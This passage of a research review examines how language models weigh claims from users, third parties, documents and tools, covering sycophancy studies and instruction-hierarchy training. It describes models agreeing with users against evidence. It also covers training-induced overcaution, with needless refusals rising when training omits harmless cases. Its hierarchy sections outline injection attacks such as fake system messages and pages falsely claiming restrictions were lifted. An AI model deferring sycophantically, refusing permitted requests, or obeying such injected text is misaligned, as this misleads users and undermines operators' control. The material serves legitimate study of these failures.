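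The arithmetic and medical studies also differed in whether models could reason before answering. Kawada and Kellis made theirs answer at once, while Roy and colleagues let theirs reason. Among the Claude models, resistance to the tool grew from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 5, while the radiologist's influence stayed fairly constant. Llama-3.3-70B also examined tool results more closely than its predecessor did. Newer models may therefore have learned to check tools without becoming equally careful about quoted experts. But Haiku 4.5 used a different reasoning setting from the other Claude models, and the two studies had no models in common.

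The wording of the human's claim could explain more of the conflict. In the experiments where people had less influence than documents or tools, they mostly presented their claims as opinions, with phrases such as "I assume" or "I believe". In the medical study, the person was an expert reporting a finding. Expert titles also gave people more influence in the experiments that changed only the person's title and kept the wording fixed.

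Reliability explains less about why moving "my calculator showed 137" into a tool message made it much more persuasive, or why the tool's advantage reversed in the same Llama model when the subject changed. It also can't explain why the order of two sentences had a larger effect on the models than whether a user or a document made the claim.

The medical study leaves open whether the speaker or the channel made the difference. Roy and colleagues identify two missing conditions that would help settle this, one with the tool's finding quoted in the user's text and one with the radiologist's finding returned by a tool. If Opus 5 ignored the tool's finding and followed the radiologist's, the speaker mattered. If it did the opposite, it was responding to the channel, and perhaps treating anything in the user's text as the user's own view. For the freight agent, the same test would compare a customer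 who quotes the port's website with a website that quotes the harbour master.

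## Experiments that separate agreement with the user from use of evidence

Suppose a customer tells the freight agent, "I believe the ferry is cancelled", and the agent books a lorry. The agent may have treated the claim as evidence, or it may have deferred to the customer, who is both the source of the claim and the reader of the reply. To separate these explanations, a tester can attribute the same opinion to somebody else or keep the customer from seeing the reply.

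### A short history of sycophancy research

Research on sycophancy in language models dates from 2022, when Ethan Perez and colleagues reported that models tend to agree with their users and that larger models do so more. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues traced part of this tendency to the human ratings used in training, which often favour replies that agree with the rater. The subject became widely known in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that agreed with users uncritically.

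Many experiments compare a model's answer to a question alone with its answer when the user's opinion is added. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven models with about 7 billion parameters four-option exam questions, each preceded by the user's stated belief in a randomly chosen wrong answer. On average, the models agreed with the user 64 percent of the time, far above the 25 percent expected from guessing. This doesn't show why they agreed, because a model that treated the user's opinion as evidence from a knowledgeable stranger would also have moved towards the user's answer.

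### The same opinion from a third party

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, added the missing control. They asked models about uncertain matters, such as how an unfinished conversation would end, whether an action was moral, and whether a behaviour would be acceptable in a particular country. The model received a relevant piece of evidence and stated the probability of an outcome as a percentage, under three conditions:

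1. nobody expressed an opinion;
2. a third party, identified only by a common first name, believed that the outcome would occur;
3. the user believed it, with "I" in place of the name.

Atwell and colleagues measured each change in log-odds. Suppose the freight agent has read a storm warning and puts the probability of a cancellation at 0.45. Its estimate rises to 0.50 if the prompt adds that Emma, a third party, believes the ferry is cancelled, and to 0.60 if the prompt attributes that belief to the user instead. The log-odds go from −0.20 to 0 to 0.41, so Emma's opinion adds 0.20 and attributing it to the user adds another 0.41. If Emma and the user are equally well informed, the additional 0.41 can't be a response to evidence.

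The table shows the results when each model gave a single estimate. The last two columns convert the shifts into reliabilities, meaning how often a speaker would have to be right, on a question with two possible outcomes, for a Bayesian to shift as far as the model did.

| Model | Third party's step | Further step for the user | Implied reliability, third party | Implied reliability, user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
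| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 | 49% | 76% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 | 48% | 63% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 | 57% | 66% |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 | 55% | 57% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 | 58% | 60% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 52% | 54% |

The further step for the user was statistically significant in every model. (The user's implied reliability comes from the total shift between no opinion and the user's opinion, which Atwell and colleagues reported separately and which doesn't always equal the sum of the two steps.)

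The evidence of deference is the difference between the two speakers' effects. The small Llama models gave an opinion no weight when it came from a named third party, but considerable weight when it came from the user. In GPT-4o mini, most of the shift occurred when the third party spoke, and the user added little. The size of the user's effect is not itself evidence of deference, because none of the implied reliabilities for the user is absurd. Someone who assumes that strangers are right two times in three would have moved further than most of these models did.

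The control has two weaknesses, which bias the estimate of deference in opposite directions. A model may reasonably assume that users know more about their own situation than Emma does, in which case part of the extra step is updating. Users who mention only Emma's opinion may also be hinting that they share it, as Atwell and colleagues expected. Part of the third party's step would then be deference, and the extra step would understate the total deference.

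BASIL also measures how far each answer departs from Bayes' theorem. The model states the probability of the outcome before the evidence, and how likely the evidence would be with and without that outcome. Suppose the agent gives a cancellation a probability of 0.2 before the storm warning, and expects such a warning on 60 percent of days with a cancellation and 15 percent of other days. The probability after the warning should then be

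(0.6 × 0.2)/(0.6 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 0.8) = 0.5.

The agent's estimates were 0.45 with no opinion, 0.50 with Emma's and 0.60 with the user's, so its errors were 0.05, 0 and 0.10. Atwell and colleagues found that when the user's opinion raised a model's estimate, the error generally grew if the estimate was already too high and usually shrank if it was too low, which follows almost from arithmetic alone. The calculation also treats the opinion as having no value as evidence. The measure can therefore show that a user moved the model away from what the storm warning supports, but not that the model moved further than a sensible listener would.

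### Credible sources, users and strangers

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad ran a wider set of comparisons in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (October 2026). They tested two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, and two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. They took MMLU-Pro questions that the tested model had answered correctly and added a sentence endorsing the wrong option that was most plausible according to another model, Llama-3.3-70B.

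Credible sources, such as a professor, a textbook or several experts who agreed, moved the models far more often than the user did, and the user moved them more often than a neutral third party did. Models also followed a source more as its stated accuracy rose from 20 to 50 to 90 percent. With ten options, the usual number in MMLU-Pro, these accuracies should multiply the odds of the answer the source names by 2.25, 9 and 81, so even the least accurate source should have had some influence.

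The user's advantage over the neutral third party agrees with BASIL, but the wording could explain some of it. The user said "I believe the answer is [option]", while a typical third-party prompt said "I asked someone else, and they said the answer was [option]". The second sentence is hearsay and the user doesn't endorse it, so a careful listener might give it less weight.

Shapira and colleagues then wrote prompts in which the user and another source disagreed. In one, a university professor gave one wrong answer and the user believed another. The researchers also swapped the two answers and the order of the sentences, so a preference for a particular option or position couldn't explain the result. When models abandoned their original answer, they more often switched to the answer from whichever source the prompt presented as more trustworthy, in many cases by a large margin. If the models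 were mainly agreeing with the user, they should have switched to the user's answer more often.

They also compared a tool's output with a user's report of it. In one condition, the model called a lookup tool that returned a wrong answer. In the other, the user said that the tool had returned that answer. The tool's output was among the most influential sources, but the user's report moved most of the models nearly as much. For these models, where the claim appeared to come from mattered more than whether it arrived in a tool message or a user message. Kawada and Kellis found a much larger advantage for the tool message in arithmetic, but they tested older, open-weight models that had to answer immediately.

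### When the user cannot see the answer

If a model agrees with users to please them, it should agree less when they will never read its answer. Shapira and colleagues tested this with two versions of the same prompt. In one, the model's answer went to the user, who could respond. In the other, it went only to a private grader, and the user could not learn what it was. Both versions stated that the score depended only on factual correctness.

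The user's false belief shifted the models' answers by similar amounts in both versions. Two checks make it less likely that the models had overlooked the instructions. Shapira and colleagues asked them who would receive the answer, and gave them a choice between two actions called RELAY and SAFE. In one version of this choice, RELAY earned 0.8 points if the user received the response and nothing otherwise, while SAFE always earned 0.4. A model maximising its points should choose RELAY when the user receives the response and SAFE when only the grader does.

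This is good evidence against the explanation that the model internally favors the right answer but gives the wrong one because this particular reader will like it. It is weaker evidence against deference in general, for three reasons.

First, agreement could be a habit. If training rewarded a model for agreeing with users, and users could nearly always see its replies, nothing in training would have taught it to stop agreeing when users couldn't see them. Similarly, someone who learned to say "please" to avoid being scolded may say it to a voice-operated lift, which can't scold them. Training for approval could therefore have produced the agreement even if the prospect of approval doesn't affect the model's next answer.

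Second, both versions told the model that the user's approval would not affect its score, so a model that sought approval only to raise its score would have had no reason to agree in either version. A more sensitive test would add a version in which the user awards the score.

The third problem is that the private grader is itself a claim in the prompt. The model reads that the user can't see its answer, and the test works only if the model believes this. The choice between RELAY and SAFE shows that a model can use this information when the rules of a game mention it. But it could do that by treating the claim as part of the game, without believing that the user really can't see its answer.

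The result also shows that deference need not depend on the user seeing the answer. A model may give too much weight to the user's opinion as evidence, as some people overrate whatever a friend tells them. It would then give the same answer in private, but still trust the user's opinion more than that of an equally well-informed stranger.

### An expert user and somebody else's expert

If models treat a user's opinion as evidence, an expert's opinion should influence them more than a beginner's. Wang and colleagues tested this by having users introduce themselves as beginners, intermediates or experts in the subject of the question. They also rewrote the introductions in the third person, so that "I am an expert, and I believe" became "an expert, and they believe". The table shows how often the four models trained to follow instructions agreed with the wrong answer.

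| Model | User, beginner | User, expert | Third party, beginner | Third party, expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43% | 40% | 23% | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49% | 46% | 24% | 35% |
| Mistral-7B | 63% | 62% | 40% | 45% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 78% | 78% | 51% | 61% |

Wang and colleagues concluded that expertise hardly matters and that the models fail to represent it. The first two columns support this, but the last two don't. When the expert was someone other than the user, expertise raised agreement by 6 to 11 percentage points. These models could therefore distinguish beginners from experts, but did not use the distinction when users described their own expertise. The other three models, which had no such training, showed no consistent effect of a third party's expertise.

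The table also includes a third-party control that is more closely matched than BASIL's, because the user and the third party have the same stated expertise. All four models agreed with the user more often than with the third party. They even agreed more with a beginner user than with an expert third party, which is hard to justify as a response to evidence.

Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, found the same contrast in 14 open-weight models, using about 42,000 factual questions with short answers. Accuracy varied by at most 2 percentage points depending on whether users claimed expertise in the subject, claimed it in another subject or said they had none. But when the user reported that "an expert in this area" had given a wrong answer, accuracy was 16 points lower than when the prompt contained no opinion. This fits the experiments in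 which a third party's rank or title had a large effect.

The most influential wording that Seo and colleagues tested was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" With a wrong answer in place of X, it cut accuracy from 57 to 28 percent. The drop could reflect extreme deference, but it could equally reflect conditional answering, because the question is about what "we" think and the prompt has already given that opinion. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that this wording may change the task, and suggest attributing the shared opinion to the user and a third party instead.

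Wang's results still seem to contradict those of Shapira and colleagues, in which credible sources had more influence than users. Newer models can't fully explain the difference, because Shapira and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, two of the models in the table above. In Llama, a false claim raised the log-odds of the named answer by 5.6 when it came from the user and by 6.5 when it came from a reliable source. In Qwen, the increases were 16.4 and 25.0.

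The most likely explanation is the wording. In Wang's prompts, both the user and the third party "believe" an answer. In Shapira and colleagues' prompts, the user "believes" it, while a professor "known for reliable judgments" *says* that it is the answer. Wang's comparison isolates the effect of changing the person, while Shapira and colleagues' shows that a firm statement from a recommended source can outweigh a user's more tentative one. The questions also came from different datasets, so confirming this explanation would require swapping the verbs on the same questions.

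### Questions, assertions and professed certainty

How firmly users state an opinion affects models more than what users say about their qualifications. In the experiments by Seo and colleagues, "I am not very sure that the answer is X" was the least persuasive wording, whether X was right or wrong. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) found more sycophancy when users made statements than when they asked questions. Sycophancy also increased when users expressed more certainty or wrote in the first person.

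Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, measured certainty and sentence form together. They suggested an answer to a model, suggested the opposite in another prompt, and calculated

S = log₁₀[P(answer A when the user suggests A)/P(answer A when the user suggests not-A)].

A score of 0 means the suggestion made no difference, and a score of 1 means the model gave answer A ten times as often when the user suggested it. When Llama 4 Scout had to pick the better of two responses, a tentative request to consider that "maybe it's A" made it pick A about twice as often (a score of 0.28). "Consider that it's certainly A" made it pick A 68 times as often (1.83). Leading questions such as "Isn't it certainly A?" scored close to zero.

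Across six models, greater certainty from the user generally raised scores. Claude Haiku 4.5 was an exception on debate questions. Its average score was −0.35 when the user expressed certainty, so it was less likely to give an answer when the user suggested it.

Bhalla and Gligorić argue that these shifts must be sycophancy, because professed certainty adds no facts or arguments. But a firmer claim can be stronger evidence, as with the notes in the trivia experiment. A listener should ignore how certain a speaker sounds only if people's certainty is unrelated to how often they are right. Their argument is stronger for moral and debate questions, where a stranger's certainty is a poorer guide.

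The large effect of "consider that" may also come from compliance, since the phrase is an instruction. On the debate questions, some prompts stated that something "is certainly the case", without mentioning "I" or any other speaker. A shift after such a sentence may have nothing to do with the user.

A model may also leave a false statement unchallenged because the user asked about something else. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) compares how seven models responded when users asked directly whether a false statement was true and when students asked for study resources about it or professors asked for academic papers. The direct questions showed which statements the models could recognise as false, yet most of the models objected less often when asked for resources or papers. They also objected less when the user had found the statement in a textbook than when it came from a friend. The professors'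 requests differed from the students' in the task as well as the speaker, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of a user's expertise.

### Different baselines

These experiments all measure how a user's opinion affects a model, but they compare it with different things.

| Comparison | What can cause a difference |
|---|---|
| User's opinion against no opinion (the basic test by Wang and colleagues) | Updating, deference, compliance or conditional answering |
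| User's opinion against a third party's (Atwell and colleagues) | Deference, or a belief that the user knows more |
| Expert user against beginner (Wang and colleagues; Seo and colleagues) | The weight the model gives to users' claims about themselves |
| User's opinion against a credible source's (Shapira and colleagues) | The source's greater reliability, minus any extra weight for the user |
| User's opinion against its opposite (Bhalla and Gligorić) | Everything in the first row, measured in both directions |

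A model can therefore follow users often, ignore their credentials, prefer them to strangers and still agree with a professor over them. Suppose the freight agent treats any user as right 80 percent of the time, an unknown third party as right 65 percent and a harbour master as right 95 percent. It would show all four patterns, and it would also give users too much weight if they were no better informed than anybody else.

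The size of the user's extra influence varied across the comparisons. It was small in GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 but large in the two smallest Llama models. The four models in Wang's table, which were also small, agreed with expert users between 5 and 17 percentage points more often than with third-party experts. Model size may explain part of the variation, but the tasks also differed.

### Wishes instead of opinions

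A user's wish is almost never evidence about the facts, though their opinion may be. If a customer says "I really want the ferry to be running", the agent learns nothing about whether it is running. An ideal Bayesian would give the same answer with or without the wish, so experiments can use wishes to detect agreement that isn't a response to evidence.

Shapira and colleagues included wishes such as "I'd be pleased if you said" a given answer in their tests of the two small open-weight models. Llama-3.1-8B gave in to a wish on 58 percent of questions, about as often as it gave in to an opinion or an expression of doubt (57 percent). Qwen2.5-7B gave in to wishes more often than to opinions or expressions of doubt (74 percent against 51). A wish isn't evidence that an answer is correct, so updating on evidence can't fully explain how these two models respond to users.

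The models may still have been complying with a request instead of trying to please the user, because "Please let it be" a given answer is close to asking the model to choose it. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) includes a useful control prompt in which a professor is "really hoping" for a particular answer. If the models defer to the user, the professor's wish should have less effect than the user's. If the two wishes have the same effect, the models are more likely reacting to any answer that the prompt singles out.

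### Measures against sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues tested two system prompts meant to make a model less sycophantic towards its users. One asked the model to avoid being overly agreeable and to check users' claims before accepting them. The other asked it to put truth before approval and not to change its answer just because the user pushed back. Neither prompt mentioned experts, textbooks or tools.

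But the prompts also made models less responsive to reliable sources. In half of the questions in this test, the model had first answered wrongly and the suggestion was the right answer, so accepting some of the suggestions it now rejected would have improved its answers. The drop in uptake from users correlated with the drop in uptake from reliable sources at 0.87 in the four recent models and 0.90 in the two small ones, for which the researchers also tried changing internal activations.

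The models also differed in this way without an added system prompt. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21 percent of the time and the reliable source's 27 percent of the time. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 78 and 98 percent. A benchmark that measured only agreement with users would rank Opus 5 far higher, but Opus 5 also distinguished less between the user and the reliable source. The odds of adopting a suggestion were about 1.4 times higher for Opus 5 when it came from the reliable source, and about 14 times higher for Sonnet 5. The two models may simply differ in how readily they change their first answers, so the tests that change only the system prompt are more informative.

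A high correlation doesn't show that the two drops are equally large. If three measures cut uptake from users by 10, 20 and 30 percentage points, and uptake from sources by 1, 2 and 3, the correlation would be perfect, but the small loss of uptake from sources would be worth accepting. Part of the drop may also come from the model sensibly following its instructions. Most of the sources' claims were reported in the user's message, so a model told to check the user's claims might also check whether a professor had said what the user reported. This wouldn't explain a drop in uptake from a tool's own output.

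The instructions also reduced some kinds of influence more than others. The table shows how often the small models gave in to the user, with and without the prompt telling them not to be overly agreeable.

| What the user offers | Llama-3.1-8B | With the prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wish | 58% | 4% | 74% | 42% |
| An opinion or doubt | 57% | 22% | 51% | 48% |
| A claimed reason | 90% | 79% | 72% | 70% |

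In both models, the prompt reduced the effect of users' wishes most and the effect of their claimed reasons least. This order is roughly right, since a reason deserves more attention than a wish, but the claimed reasons contained little actual reasoning. Typically, the user said that the question's wording ruled out the other choices, without saying how. Even with the prompt, then, users could still sway the models by sounding as if they had an argument.

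Bhalla and Gligorić reduced sycophancy more successfully with worked examples than with the instruction "Do not be sycophantic", which was unreliable and increased sycophancy in some models. The examples took the model through five steps, including what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite, and brought the sycophancy score close to zero in most models. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model they checked for side effects, still changed its answers when the prompt contained explicit evidence for or against a claim. This suggests that a model can become less sycophantic without ignoring evidence, although they didn't test whether it still accepted a reliable source's word.

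Dubois and colleagues reduced sycophancy by turning users' statements into questions before the model answered, which worked more reliably than telling the model not to be sycophantic. This is suitable when the user is only guessing. But if a customer on the quay tells a freight agent "the ferry is cancelled", changing the message to "Is the ferry cancelled?" removes the customer's report, which is the best evidence the agent has.

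## What training changes

A system prompt that discourages sycophancy lasts for one conversation, but training changes a model's weights and so affects every later conversation. Companies turn a *base model*, which only predicts text, into an assistant through further training called *post-training*. Post-training can teach the model whose instructions to follow when they conflict. A model that learns to obey its system prompt over a web page might also believe its system prompt more readily. If so, experiments that move a claim between channels partly measure the effects of this training.

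### How instruction-hierarchy training works

In 2024, Eric Wallace and colleagues introduced the instruction hierarchy and a way to train models to follow it. They ranked system messages first, user messages second and tool messages last. OpenAI later added developer messages between system and user messages. The hierarchy's main purpose was security. If a system message tells a model to keep a PIN secret, for example, the model should do so even when a user asks for it.

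Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, turn the ranking into a procedure. (They work at OpenAI and are not the Guo and colleagues who tested hints from dogs.) The instructions in each message allow some set of responses. The model starts with B₀, the set of all possible responses, and goes through the messages from the highest rank to the lowest. If Cᵢ is the set that message i allows, then

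Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if they don't.

Suppose the developer tells the freight agent to use either the ferry or a lorry, and the customer asks for a lorry, so only the lorry remains. If a web page then tells the agent to book the ferry, the agent ignores the page because the ferry is no longer an option.

Each training example in IH-Challenge combines a high-priority instruction, a lower-priority message written to make the model break it, and a short program that checks the response. The instructions are easy to follow, such as including a certain word, so a failure reflects the conflict rather than the difficulty of the task. A second language model drafts the lower-priority message, tries it on the model in training, and revises it within a fixed number of attempts. The model in training then answers several times, and reinforcement learning makes the answers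 that pass the check more likely.

A model could score well on such examples by refusing whenever a prompt mentions a password. Guo and colleagues therefore added tasks where a harmless request looks forbidden and refusing counts as a failure.

Training GPT-5-Mini this way raised its average score on 16 tests of the hierarchy from 84 to 94 percent. Paid testers who could keep refining their attacks succeeded in 36 percent of tasks against the original model and 12 percent against the trained one. The model's score on difficult science questions stayed at 83 percent. It became slightly worse at ordinary chat, where its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 71 to 66 percent.

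### Reasoning about conflicts

In *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) trained models to reason, before answering, about how the user's request relates to the system prompt. They took about 7,200 examples from an existing dataset in which the system prompt sets a checkable rule, such as highlighting at least eight sections. In half of them, another language model rewrote the user's request to conflict with the rule, for instance by asking for no special formatting. The reward still depended only on whether the answer followed the system prompt's rule.

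The table shows scores on a separate test, IHEval, in cases where instructions conflicted. The reminder is a system prompt that tells the model to think about possible conflicts and give the system prompt priority. The trained models also received this reminder.

| Model | Reasoning only | With reminder | With reminder, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 20.2% | 20.0% | 38.3% |
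| Qwen3-4B | 32.1% | 34.3% | 57.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.8% | 46.5% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 40.7% | 47.8% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 71.1% | 91.0% | 92.5% |

Training helped the smaller models most. Qwen3.6-35B gained nearly 20 points from the reminder alone and less than 2 more from training, so it could already apply the ranking once the prompt stated it. When Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with random rewards, its IHEval score did not improve, so the gains depended on rewarding the right behaviour.

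Hierarchy training changed the Qwen models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, by less than half a point compared with the reminder alone. If the trained models respond differently to claims, lost knowledge is therefore unlikely to be the cause, which makes them good candidates for testing whether the training affects belief.

Many of the models in belief experiments follow the instruction hierarchy poorly. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested three older models, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-7B. When a system instruction conflicted with a user instruction, they followed the system instruction less than 18 percent of the time. Attribution had a larger effect. When both instructions were in the user message and came from people of different status, such as a chief executive and an intern, the models followed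 the higher-status person 31 to 61 percent of the time, though the comparison is rough because the two tests arranged the instructions differently. If these models believe a claim more readily in one channel than another, a well-learned hierarchy is an unlikely explanation.

### Authority over actions and credibility about facts

The hierarchy ranks instructions, not factual claims. A claim such as "the ferry is cancelled" doesn't rule out any response by itself, but it can change what an instruction requires. Suppose the developer tells the agent to book the ferry, or a lorry if the ferry is cancelled, and the port's website reports a cancellation. The agent now has to book a lorry to obey the developer, even though the report came from the lowest-ranking channel. An agent that dismissed the report because of its rank would be disobeying the developer.

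*IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) measured how well models prioritize instructions by source. Across 32 model configurations, models followed the system prompt over conflicting user instructions in 85 percent of cases on average, and the user's request over conflicting instructions in tool output in 70 percent. Models that did well on the first test could still do poorly on the second.

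Models often accept claims more readily from sources whose instructions have lower priority. In the arithmetic experiments by Kawada and Kellis, every model accepted wrong values for expressions such as 4 × 28 + 15 more often from a tool than from a user. This was especially true of Llama-3.1-70B, even though it was one of the models that usually let the user's instruction override the system prompt.

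How well a model follows the instruction hierarchy affects what a belief test can show. If a model reliably ignores orders in tool output but changes its answer when a tool reports a fact, it is probably not just obeying the tool. If it often obeys such orders, it may have read the report as a hint about what to answer. But the better a model has learned to obey its system prompt, the more plausible it is that a claim placed there changed its answer through compliance.

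Testers should still check whether a model obeys instructions that resemble the claim. McCauley and colleagues found that several models resisted instructions to take unauthorised actions better than instructions to change the language or factual content of a reply. A model that refuses a web page's instruction to make a purchase might still follow the page's instruction to report that the ferry is cancelled.

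### How training could blur the distinction

Hierarchy training could change belief as a side effect, because some attempts to override an instruction rely on a false statement. For example, a user may present part of their message as a new system message, or a web page may include a false statement that the developer has lifted a restriction. One test in IH-Challenge used fake system messages that gave authority to the attacker, and the trained model resisted them better than the original model did. To resist such an attack, a model must discount a claim about who is speaking, or at least not act on it.

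Suspicion of low-priority messages is sensible for claims about authority, because a message's role is better evidence of its origin than its text is. The same suspicion would be a mistake for ordinary facts such as ferry times. A prankster has a strong motive to impersonate the developer, but most web pages that list a ferry as cancelled do so because it was cancelled. A model has little opportunity to learn this difference from training examples in which nearly every low-priority message is hostile.

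Guo and colleagues found a similar side effect with refusals. When they trained the model without the tasks that penalised unnecessary refusals, its score for resisting attacks was slightly higher (95.7 against 94.1 percent), but its score for avoiding unnecessary refusals fell from 95 to 83 percent, and its score for helpfulness on safety-sensitive requests fell from 77 to 61 percent. Training on conflicts alone thus made the model too cautious about harmless requests, and it might similarly make a model too sceptical of true statements unless the training also includes low-priority messages that the model should believe.

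### Published rules about claims

OpenAI's and Anthropic's published rules for their models cover instructions more than factual claims. In its 2024 rules, which the blogger Mowshowitz quotes in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, OpenAI assumes that files and tool outputs contain "untrusted data". The phrase could mean that a file has no authority or that its contents are probably unreliable.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a major revision on 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and judged the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged. A new section covers the use of context, such as memories and earlier conversations. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), it explains how the model should use this context to understand people's intentions and preferences.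 Doing so is different from judging a factual claim, such as whether a ferry is running.

Some of the new rules in OpenAI's Model Spec concern reliability. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that under these rules a model should weigh the usefulness of context against the risk that it is out of date or that the model has misunderstood it. In one example, an agent pays bills automatically but asks first if the bank details have changed. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an earlier revision, in August, as clarifying how assistants should handle "false or unsupported premises".

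The bank example shows why a request for confirmation is poor evidence of disbelief. Suppose asking takes 1 euro's worth of the customer's time, while paying the wrong account costs 50 euros. The agent should ask whenever the probability of a mistake exceeds 1/50, or 2 percent. An agent that is 95 percent sure of the new details should ask even though it believes them.

Another rule in the October revision affects tests of whether a model believes it is being tested. OpenAI wants its models to treat the side effects of their actions as real unless someone explicitly instructs them otherwise, even when the task looks like a simulation. Let φ be "this booking system is a simulation". A freight agent that follows the rule will avoid clogging the system with test bookings whether it observes φ or ¬φ, so its caution doesn't reveal which it believes. If the tester instructs the agent to treat the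 side effects as unreal, it may change its behaviour only to comply. To test such a model's beliefs, the tester needs a decision that the rule doesn't cover, such as a bet on whether a lorry will arrive.

Anthropic also uses its rules in training. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its Claude models. In its summary, Anthropic names three kinds of "principals" whose interests and wishes Claude has to balance: Anthropic, the operators who build applications on the model, and the users. Documents, search results and tool outputs are not principals. This settles whose wishes Claude should serve, but being a principal does not make someone's claims accurate. For example, a user may misremember a sailing time that a timetable gives correctly.

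### Base models and post-trained models

Li and colleagues compared base models with their post-trained versions, using the reliance ratio from their experiments on users and documents. A ratio above 1 means the user had more influence than the document. In the Llama family, the average ratio fell from 1.19 before post-training to 0.85 afterwards, so the models went from favouring users to favouring documents. In Qwen3, it fell from 0.95 to 0.84.

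The ratio doesn't show whether the document gained influence or the user lost it. The table gives the underlying odds ratios before and after post-training, with Qwen3's thinking mode turned off.

| Model and questions | User | Document | Reliance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, commonsense | 10.0 → 12.5 | 7.8 → 11.4 | 1.28 → 1.09 |
| Llama3-8B, arithmetic | 59.8 → 12.1 | 49.9 → 18.5 | 1.20 → 0.65 |
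| Llama3-70B, commonsense | 12.9 → 7.0 | 10.6 → 8.1 | 1.22 → 0.86 |
| Llama3-70B, arithmetic | 42.6 → 4.1 | 53.3 → 6.0 | 0.80 → 0.68 |
| Qwen3-8B, commonsense | 10.1 → 15.9 | 10.5 → 17.1 | 0.96 → 0.93 |
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 9.4 → 15.6 | 12.3 → 16.0 | 0.76 → 0.97 |

In arithmetic, post-training made both Llama models much less responsive to both sources, and the ratio of user to document influence fell because the user lost more influence than the document. Better arithmetic might explain part of this in the 70B model, whose accuracy without any claim in the prompt rose from 45 to 60 percent, but it can't explain the result for the 8B model, whose accuracy stayed at 32 percent. In Qwen3-8B, post-training made both sources more influential. The user gained more than the document in arithmetic, so the ratio rose, against the general trend. It is therefore too simple to say that post-training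 increases trust in documents.

Thinking before answering also lowered the ratio, from an average of 0.89 to 0.80 across the Qwen3 models. In Qwen3-8B, thinking reduced the user's odds ratio on the commonsense questions from 15.9 to 11.4 and raised the document's from 17.1 to 22.5. Both modes use the same weights, so this difference comes from how the model uses its training, not from further training. On arithmetic questions with no claim in the prompt, thinking raised accuracy from 50 to 95 percent. With thinking on, claims from either source had little influence on arithmetic answers, and the ratio was 0.99.

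These comparisons show the effect of post-training as a whole. Post-training can include examples of good answers, human ratings, reasoning exercises, safety training, and practice with retrieved documents and conflicting instructions. Any of these could change how a model treats users and documents. Li and colleagues suggest that post-training may favour authoritative sources, but they did not vary its components.

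The direction of the change also gives little support to the idea that hierarchy training caused it. Both claims were in the user message, so a hierarchy based on roles would rank them equally. OpenAI's rule about quoted text would rank the document below the user. A model that learned this rule and extended it to facts should rely less on documents after training, which would raise the ratio, but on average the ratio fell. Hierarchy training may still have raised it while another part of post-training lowered it by more.

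### Training on right and wrong claims

Li and colleagues also trained Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B further in a more controlled experiment, using two methods. The standard method used only questions without claims. The mixed method used all 13 versions of each question from their main experiments, including those with wrong or conflicting claims.

| Model and training | Kept a correct answer when contradicted | Adopted a correction |
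|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, no further training | 25% | 86% |
| Llama3-8B, standard | 38% | 79% |
| Llama3-8B, mixed | 59% | 65% |
| Qwen3-8B, no further training | 18% | 92% |
| Qwen3-8B, standard | 31% | 88% |
| Qwen3-8B, mixed | 67% | 65% |

Mixed training raised Qwen's accuracy from 11 to 52 percent when all the claims in a prompt were wrong, but lowered it from 97 to 90 percent when they were all correct. Standard training also made both models more resistant to wrong claims, although it included no claims. This is probably because it improved their accuracy on questions without claims by about 10 points.

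Part of the improvement from mixed training came from Qwen getting better at telling corrections from false claims. Before training, Qwen gave up 82 percent of its correct answers when contradicted and accepted 92 percent of corrections, a gap of 10 points. Afterwards, the figures were 33 and 65 percent, a gap of 32 points. This comparison overstates the improvement, because both starting figures were close to 100 percent and left little room for a gap. The odds of Qwen switching were 2.5 times as high for a correction as for a false claim before training, and 3.8 times as high afterwards. Much of the change was a general drop in switching, similar to the effect of prompts against sycophancy.

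This reluctance may have been the right thing to learn from the data. Across the 13 versions, each source was right half the time when it made a claim. With five options and evenly spread errors, a claim from such a source multiplies the odds of the answer it names by 0.5 × 4/0.5, or 4, compared with 8 for a stranger who is right two times in three. A model that learned how reliable these sources were should therefore have become harder to persuade. This doesn't establish whether the model would also resist a radiologist or a calculator, and rarely accepting their claims would be a fault.

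### The comparison that would isolate hierarchy training

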